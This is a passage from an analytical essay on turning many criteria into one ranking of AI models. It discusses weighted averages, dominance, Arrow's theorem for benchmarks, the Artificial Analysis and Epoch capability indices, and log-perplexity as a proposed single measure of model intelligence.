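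It doesn't help to describe the ideal more fully. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, think Kelp's maximum is correct as a framework but too far removed from what scientists do. They propose five conditions that someone must meet to understand a phenomenon ideally by means of a theory:

- The theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough.
- The theory is intelligible to the person.
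- The person can extract enough truths from it, even if it contains deliberate simplifications.
- The person has reasonable grounds for endorsing it.
- It fits with the rest of what the person believes.

Hubert and Malfatti start from ideal understanding so that they can set aside who the person is and what they want to achieve. They expect both to matter again for real people, who will probably approach the ideal in various ways, and they leave lesser degrees of understanding for another project. Similarly, knowing what a perfect exam looks like is not enough to rank two exams with mistakes in different places.

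Even Khalifa, who ties understanding closely to explanation, has two standards for understanding something better. As Hubert and Malfatti reconstruct his view, one person understands better than another, other things being equal, if they grasp more of the correct explanations or if their grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. He gives no rule for ranking someone who grasps more explanations but on weaker evidence.

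### What can be ranked without weights

If one person does at least as well as another on every criterion, and better on at least one, we can say that the first understands better without deciding which criterion matters most. This relation is usually called dominance. It gives a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Inferring better understanding from dominance assumes that improving on one criterion, with the others unchanged, never makes understanding worse. Wilkenfeld says he knows of no clear counterexample.

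Suppose three models each receive scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, use and justification in one subject. The table gives the scores and five ways of combining them. The weights are in the order accuracy, use, justification. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, and the minimum is a model's lowest score.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
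| Use | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Justification | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

X and Y both dominate Z, so any weighted average that gives each criterion some weight puts Z last. Neither X nor Y dominates the other. X's weighted average exceeds Y's by 0.3 × (weight on accuracy − weight on use), so X ranks above Y if accuracy has more weight than use, and below Y if it has less. Y has the higher geometric mean and the higher minimum, because X's low score on use pulls both down. X and Z have the same minimum, although X scores higher than Z on two criteria and the same on the third.

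X and Y tie because the criteria are weighted equally, so the tie isn't evidence that they understand the subject equally well. If they did, any small improvement to X would make it the better of the two. But if X's accuracy rose to 0.91, X still wouldn't dominate Y, which would remain well ahead on use. Someone who was unsure how to rank them before would be just as unsure after the change.

The tie also depends on how the examiner scored accuracy. Suppose X scores 0.81 and Y scores 0.36 on a harder test, the squares of their old accuracy scores. Neither model has changed, and X is still the more accurate one, but with equal weights X now leads by 0.67 to 0.62.

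### What could justify a weighting?

A purpose could justify the weights. Wilkenfeld gives the examples of a bridge-builder, for whom the ability to use physics matters most, and someone writing a textbook on theoretical physics, for whom accuracy matters most. Baumberger says that a close fit with the facts can outweigh ease of use for people who need reliable projections of regional climate, but that ease of use often matters more in teaching. The purpose doesn't need to supply exact weights, because a buyer choosing between X and Y only needs to know whether accuracy or use matters more.

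A purpose may also require a cut-off instead of an average. Baumberger allows for a minimum on each criterion, or a combined minimum that lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A buyer who requires at least 0.6 on each criterion would accept Y but not X, while one who requires a total of 2.0 would accept both.

A score with weights chosen for one purpose measures only how well a model's understanding suits that purpose. The ranking can reverse for a buyer with a different purpose, so it does not show which model understands the subject better overall.

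A common unit would be another reason to use one scale. A hospital that values accuracy and use because both prevent mistakes in treatment could estimate how many mistakes each would prevent and add them up. An examiner might count correct answers to counterfactual questions. This works only if the unit includes everything that matters. A model that gives correct answers for bad reasons might make no mistakes during the count, so the count would miss its poor justification.

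The third possibility is that a fact about understanding itself determines how its parts combine. For example, a garden measuring 9 metres by 5 and one measuring 6 by 8 both need 28 metres of fence, but the first needs 45 square metres of turf and the second needs 48. Nobody has to choose weights for length and width, because geometry determines how they combine into a perimeter or an area. A theory of understanding that did this for accuracy and use would justify a single scale. Kelp's theory has the right form to do this but gives no formula, and neither Wilkenfeld nor Baumberger claims to have one.

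### When only rankings are available

An examiner who distrusts the scores could keep only the order of the models on each criterion. This removes the problem with the harder accuracy test, which changed the scores but not the order. But rankings can be difficult to combine too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU. They ranked three older models by accuracy, by speed and by the shortness of their answers:

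| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No model comes first by majority because each loses to another on most of the criteria.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn several voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

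- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking with no circles.
- **Pareto:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B, and a third option makes no difference.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail.

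The "voters" can be criteria instead of people. Morreau discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's proposal to apply the theorem to scientific theories, with the criteria for a good theory as the voters. Accuracy, use and justification could take the same role. In that case, no rule could rank every possible set of models by their understanding, using only the three rankings, and still meet Arrow's conditions.

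The theorem doesn't rule out that one model understands a subject better than another. Its Pareto condition requires that a model ranked higher on every criterion comes out higher overall. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular set of rankings will cause a problem. For X, Y and Z, a majority vote puts Z last and leaves X and Y tied, because each beats the other on one criterion and they tie on justification. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that uses the scores themselves, such as a weighted average, though such a rule has to assume that points on different criteria are comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists are now less interested in the theorem as a purely negative result than in the trade-offs it reveals.

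In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply these ideas to multi-task benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it uses only the rankings on each task. Arrow's theorem applies to ordinal benchmarks. Popular ordinal benchmarks violate the independence condition because they rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

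Their example has three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Counting every pairwise win, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 each and model 3 has 7. Then a fourth model arrives. It comes just behind model 2 on every task, so the first three models stay in the same order relative to one another. But model 2 gains nine wins over the newcomer and model 1 gains only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, but their rankings give 16, and model 2 leads either way.)

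Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven ordinal benchmarks and searched for weaker models that would change the ranking most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move half the length of the ranking or more.

One study tested cardinal benchmarks, which average scores across tasks, by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. By the study's calculation, this shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, which affects the average in the same way as giving the task less weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six rather different tasks, these changes could move one of the 100 models studied by about 85 places. That result allowed one task to count a hundred times as much as another, but even when no task counted more than twice as much as another, a model could move by about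 45 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank the models similarly, the largest move was about nine places out of 28. Across the cardinal benchmarks, differences between the tasks' rankings and instability in the overall ranking had a correlation of 0.96.

These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most disruptive changes, and an ordinary change of weights would usually have less effect. The benchmarks are also old. But the pattern fits the example of X and Y. Weights matter a great deal when models are good at different things and little when one model is better at nearly everything.

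Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic, because real rankings do not come in every possible combination. They examined 198,702 cases from MMLU, each with a small set of models and three to six criteria. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when three criteria were all versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

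However, a consistent ranking is not evidence that the criteria measure one thing. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, a different model did best on each of accuracy, speed and shortness, but the majority vote still produced a consistent ranking.

When models can't be ranked consistently, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one that beats every other model. If there isn't one, they suggest reporting a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests. Forty gave a full ranking, and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Eighteen of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the original set of models. They recommend choosing from the shortlist according to what the model is for.

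## How do current indices turn many tests into one number?

Most organisations that publish a single score for each model calculate it in one of two ways. The firm Artificial Analysis chooses a weight for each test and averages the scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes that each model has one level of capability and estimates the level that best accounts for the model's scores.

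### Averaging with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. The index combines nine tests in four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total.

| Group | Test | Content | Weight | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 long office tasks | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 business workflows | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
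| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 command-line research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
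| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The firm multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% on HLE-Diamond, for example, which contributed 6.8 points to its total of 58. That total put it first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The weight for AA-Omniscience has two parts, 10% for accuracy and 5% for not giving wrong answers when the model doesn't know. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which have no maximum, so the firm must convert them before averaging them with percentages.

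Artificial Analysis chose the tests, the groups and the weights itself. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* recommends the index as a more useful way to compare language models than any other existing metric, but says it may not suit every use. Although the four groups have equal weight, a test's share of the score depends on how the firm grouped the tests. If it had combined coding and science into one technical group and weighted the three resulting groups equally, those tests would have made up a third of the score instead of half.

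The weights also make some questions count far more than others. Solving one more CritPt physics problem adds a quarter of a point to the index, while answering one more HLE-Diamond question correctly adds a hundredth of a point, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra is equivalent to four CritPt problems. Giving a research problem more weight than a factual question can be reasonable because it takes far more work, but the exact ratio of 25 to 1 comes from the sizes of the two tests.

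Artificial Analysis revises the index often, partly because the tests become too easy for newer models. Version 4 appeared in January 2026. For version 5, the firm added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, adopted harder or cleaner editions of three tests, and dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. It also moved towards private questions, which are harder for developers to train their models on. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index.

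A model's rank can change between versions of an index. The software company Vellum quotes version 4.1.1 scores of 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra. In version 5, Astra came second and Fable 5.1 was outside the top three. Different effort settings may explain some of that change. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where each task costs about ten times as much.

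### What the average conceals

As the table of tests shows, six models each led at least one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0, although its total was only 46. A buyer who wanted a model for command-line work and looked only at the totals would have missed it.

The two leading models had almost the same total for different reasons. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, and Astra scored 42%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 scored 59% and Astra scored 63%. Each test has a weight of 15%, so the two four-point differences cancel.

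Some differences disappear within a single test's score, before the firm applies any weights. On HLE-Diamond, both models answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but Opus 5.5 answered 58% of the knowledge questions correctly and Astra only 50%. Their overall scores, 68% and 64%, don't show that the difference lies entirely in knowledge. AA-Briefcase combines three results into one rating: whether a model did what the task required, how good its analysis was and how well it presented the work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's combined rating was about 90 points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its presentation rating was lower.

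Publishing the separate scores, as Artificial Analysis does, solves part of this problem. Readers can then see how a model's results differ between tests, but they can see differences within a test only if someone has scored its parts separately. Physics is the only academic subject with its own test in the index, CritPt, and a model's score on it doesn't show whether the model failed because it lacked a fact, chose the wrong principle or made an error in a long calculation.

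### Estimating one capability from many scores

Averages are also hard to use in practice because they require every model to take the same tests. Old models have seldom taken new tests, and giving new models the old tests reveals little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't need a common set of tests, which Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

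It rests on one equation:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

- **C** is the capability of the model. Each model has one value of C, which applies to every benchmark.
- **D** is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- **α** is the slope of the benchmark, or how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.
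- **σ** is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the expected score between 0 and 100%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which the logistic function converts to an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%. At a capability of 145, the expected scores are nearly equal, at 48% and 49%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to 145, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range.

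Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible pairings. They used a computer to find the values that made the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate.

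Some results that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks illustrate how this links models that never took the same test. GSM8K has the grade-school problems discussed earlier, OTIS Mock AIME is a practice paper for a difficult school competition, and FrontierMath is harder still.

| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
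| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 shares one test with each of them. Rearranging the equation gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. If we assume for simplicity that the slope α is 1 for both tests, GPT-4 is 1.6 units above Llama 2-70B based on their GSM8K scores, and GPT-5 is 6.5 units above GPT-4 based on their scores on the competition paper. Adding the two gaps puts GPT-5 about 8.1 units above Llama 2-70B.

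If the link is GPT-4o mini instead, the same calculation puts GPT-5 only about 6 units above Llama 2-70B, mainly because GPT-4o mini got 7% on the competition paper and GPT-4 got 1%. Near the bottom of the curve, a few lucky answers can move a model a long way. The real calculation is a compromise among all such links, and in this set of results it placed the four models at about 117, 126, 126 and 150. To limit the effect of luck, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

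Scores from two sets of data are comparable only if enough reliable results connect the sets. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, too few results connect Anthropic's internal data with the public data for Anthropic's scores to be comparable with the published ones.

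The equation does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, because the differences between them would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes would also leave the scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI explains that an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with another.

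### Are there still weights?

Nobody sets weights for the ECI by hand, but the choice of benchmarks effectively gives some skills more weight than others. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If Epoch AI added ten more mathematics benchmarks, a model's skill at mathematics would count for more.

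The estimates also change when the data or the method changes. The results for the three mathematics benchmarks were reported alongside an estimated capability of about 144 for OpenAI's o3. A later chart from Epoch AI, which used the same fixed points, gives 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval overlaps the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose best estimate was about 2.4 points lower, so small differences between neighbouring models are not very reliable.

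### How well does one capability fit?

The method assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made this assumption to test whether the simplest version would give useful results, and they suggest versions with several dimensions as future work.

The index predicts benchmark scores quite well. Expected scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Capability also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. The corresponding figure was 75% for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions,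 and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

These figures support the statistical claim that one number predicts most results. They do not establish whether the capability is a single thing, for the reason given earlier in the discussion of the thermodynamics scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies train their models for different purposes, and they cite another Epoch AI analysis that treats the pattern as a second dimension.

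The index does not represent a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's current equations include a noise term for each benchmark, which covers the difference between expected and actual scores. Some of that difference is chance, but if a model is good at coding and poor at images, the equations treat both facts as noise too. Model E in the thermodynamics example, with 90 for recall and 20 for counterfactual questions, would be rated as a middling model with two unexpected scores.

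### A separate index for each domain

Epoch AI recovers some of the lost detail with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the first two work. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 160.

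Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. A buyer who relied on the general index to choose a model for programming would have underestimated Claude.

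The domain indices can't show whether models are improving faster at software than at mathematics, because the method scales both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They are also noisier, since a model may qualify with as few as two benchmarks in the domain. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for that domain the researchers added 34 and estimated everything again before calculating the domain scores.

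Even a mathematics index gives one number for the whole subject. It puts easy school problems and research problems on the same scale according to how often models solve them. To learn whether a model can recognise a faulty proof or only produce correct answers, someone would need to test and score those two abilities separately.

### Why a stable ranking doesn't fix the distances

People use indices to rank models and to judge how far ahead a model is or how fast models are improving. Epoch AI says that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. This is right in the sense that, on a benchmark with the slope of ARC-AGI, ten extra ECI points always multiply the expected odds by about eight, where the odds for a score p are p / (1 − p).

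But the scores don't force anyone to measure progress that way. Suppose we replace each capability C with c = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D. The equation for the expected score becomes c^α / (c^α + d^α), which gives exactly the same predictions as before and ranks the models in the same order. The distances are different, as three of the capabilities estimated by Ho and colleagues show:

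| | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.65 |
| Exponential scale | 4.95 | 8.08 | 14.15 |

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 on the original scale, but almost twice as large on the exponential scale. No benchmark result could show which scale is correct, because both fit every result equally well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point by comparing the ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

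Averages of percentages have the same weakness. The full CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Astra scored 72% at high effort and Opus 5.5 scored 61% at maximum effort, a gap of 11 percentage points. If both models could solve all the removed problems, they would score 84% and about 78% on the full test, a gap of about six points. Similarly, when the whole index moved to version 5, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20.

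The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Posted prices alone can't measure that, because a new model often costs about as much as an older one but does more. Zhu therefore estimated the capability of each of 782 models, using an equation much like the ECI's, and then estimated how the price of a fixed amount of capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026.

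Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's scale. Nine of them could be checked for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions in a model's training data. The check flagged six of the nine because they behaved differently for models released in different years, after adjusting for capability. Contamination would cause this, but other changes in how developers train models might too.

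Zhu then removed the six benchmarks and estimated the capabilities again. The two rankings of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998, so hardly any model changed its place. But the price results changed a great deal. Zhu calculated them in three ways, which differ in how they handle uncertainty about each model's capability:

| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual price fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual price fall, six removed | Difference in logs |
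|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Correct for it | 53% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Draw many plausible values | 40% | 29% | 0.17 |

Removing the benchmarks changed how much extra a buyer seemed to pay for each unit of capability. With the first treatment, this premium fell by about half, so the growth in capability accounted for a much smaller fall in price. Zhu had chosen the third treatment before seeing the results, and with it the change was small enough to be due to chance. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. The safest reading is that almost perfect agreement between two rankings doesn't guarantee anything about the distances, and that in this case the distances could plausibly have changed the answer a lot.

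Claims that progress is speeding up also depend on the distances between scores. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Ho and colleagues searched their own data for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the annual gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. They also ran the search on simulated data with perfectly steady progress and found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend the search only as a prompt for further investigation.

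A nonlinear change to the scale would affect such a comparison, because steady progress on the original scale looks like constant acceleration on the exponential one. Changing only the units would not, because it would multiply both rates by the same factor. Another possible cause, according to the forum essay, is that people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If so, a change in benchmark design could look like a change in the models on both the ECI and METR's time horizon.

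Tying the distances to something with its own unit can give them a meaning. Using the link with METR's measurements, Ho and colleagues translate a year's progress at the frontier, about 0.55 units, into a 7.6-fold increase in the length of task that models can complete. Hours of human work are much easier to interpret than units of capability, and doubling them means the same thing at any point on the scale. But METR measured those hours on software tasks, so the translation only describes progress in that kind of work. A similar claim about medicine would require measuring how long medical tasks take doctors.

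## Can skill at predicting text serve as the single measure?

Every index in the previous section depends on tests that its makers chose and have to replace when models outgrow them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no exam questions. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should compare models by how well the models predict text.

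Language models first learn to predict text. In pretraining, developers train a model on huge amounts of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model. Log-perplexity is the model's average error in predicting a piece of text, and researchers calculate it on held-out text, which they exclude from the training data.

### How to calculate log-perplexity

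A base model doesn't pick one next token. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Log-perplexity uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

- **N** is the number of tokens in the text.
- **pᵢ** is the probability the model gave to token number i, based on the tokens before it.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

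Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The four values of −ln p are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.21. A better model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A perfect predictor would score 0. (Perplexity without the "log" is e raised to this number, so the better model has a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.)

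Better prediction also lets us store the text in less space. Suppose someone wants to send the line of code to a colleague in as few bits (ones and zeros) as possible, and both have a copy of the model. At each step their copies give the same probabilities, so they can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits long, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4 and three for 1/8. The line takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits with the first model and 4 bits with the second. For any text, the average number of bits per token is the log-perplexity divided by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a "compressor".

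### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on held-out code from the company's codebase. The table gives the values he discusses and the abilities he links to them. The two middle columns convert his values, assuming he used natural logarithms. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

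| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Bits per 1,000 tokens | Linked ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1,428 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1,313 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | 1,096 | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | 981–1,010 | Unknown |

He also associates values below 0.8 with large advances in cybersecurity. He expects log-perplexity to stay informative longer than benchmarks, because most of the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4. He says a measure based on it "could give us a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

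He thinks AI could produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not name a first limit or a date.

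Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. He says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and he doesn't know what will appear at the next ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay, accepts that low log-perplexity and mathematical ability have gone together, but asks how much of this is because everything about the models improves over time. The same question applies to the strong correlations between benchmarks. A further difficulty is that Pachocki matched the abilities in the table to scores after the fact.

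### Is understanding a kind of compression?

A philosophical argument also supports the measure. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can represent it in a short description and use that description to produce useful information. For example, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced those records to three laws.

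The example comes from Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, a different paper from the one discussed earlier. They think compression and understanding are closely connected but not the same. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue by copying it in shorthand, and nobody would learn anything new about the planets. On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. With such a model, a person can predict some facts from others and doesn't need to store the facts they can predict. They therefore describe compression as a consequence of understanding, or its "shadow".

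Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind today's language models, thinks that, conversely, a model that predicts text well enough must understand what the text is about. Queloz and Beckmann describe his example of a detective story. To predict the culprit's name, a model would need some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

Sutskever's argument depends on there being no easier way to predict text than by understanding it. Suppose one program completes multiplications using the rule for multiplying, and another uses a table of all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers. Both complete "37 × 46 =" with certainty, so they have the same log-perplexity on a text that contains only such multiplications. On Wilkenfeld's account, the first program does better because it gets the same information from a much shorter description. Log-perplexity doesn't reflect this difference, because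 it measures prediction error but not the size of the model. In the example of the two colleagues, the encoded line was short only because both already had the model, which might take up a trillion bits.

Held-out text is a partial remedy. If it contains products of three-digit numbers, the rule will predict them but the table won't. A defender of the measure could add that pretraining data is usually much larger than the model, so no model can store all of it. Both are good replies if a model only memorises. But models can mix rules with stored patterns, and much of any company's code follows conventions that are common in public code. A model that had stored a vast number of those conventions would predict much of OpenAI's held-out code without working out what the program does. Size alone can also lower the score. Mowshowitz attributes the unusually low log-perplexity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5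 to its larger size, but on Wilkenfeld's account extra size counts against a model.

Queloz and Beckmann think compactness also matters because people need to show others that they understand something, often within a single conversation, and to teach it. In their view, these social demands push human understanding towards a few simple principles. Nobody trains a base model to meet such demands, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which allows very good prediction but is too complicated for anyone to follow. If they are right, a low log-perplexity could be a sign of real understanding even in a model that can't give a doctor the kind of explanation she needs.

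### What an average over tokens leaves out

Sutskever's detective story also shows a problem with averaging. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and the culprit's name is one of them. If a model works out the plot and raises the probability of the right name from 10% to 90%, its log-perplexity on the novel falls by about 0.00002. A second model has no idea who did it, but learns the author's style slightly better and raises the probability of every other token by 0.1% of its old value. Its log-perplexity falls by about 0.001, which is 45 times as much.

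Log-perplexity on held-out patient records would have the same problem as a score for medicine, because most of the tokens in a record are routine wording and only a few state the diagnosis. Scoring only those few tokens would be a sensible test, but it would again rely on a set of chosen questions, which log-perplexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

PYMNTS also reports the view of Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. This is easy to show with ten predictions:

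| | Probability of the right token | Log-perplexity | Right token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.45 every time, with 0.55 for one wrong token | 0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| Model Q | 0.9 nine times, 0.0001 once | 1.02 | 9 of 10 |

Model P has the better log-perplexity although its first choice is always wrong. Model Q is nearly always right, but a single confident mistake accounts for most of its error. Real models are unlikely to differ this starkly, and over a long text, a model that predicts better usually also gets more answers right. But log-perplexity measures how well a model distributes its confidence, and a person who acts on the model's answers may care only about which answer it gives.

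### Comparing scores between models

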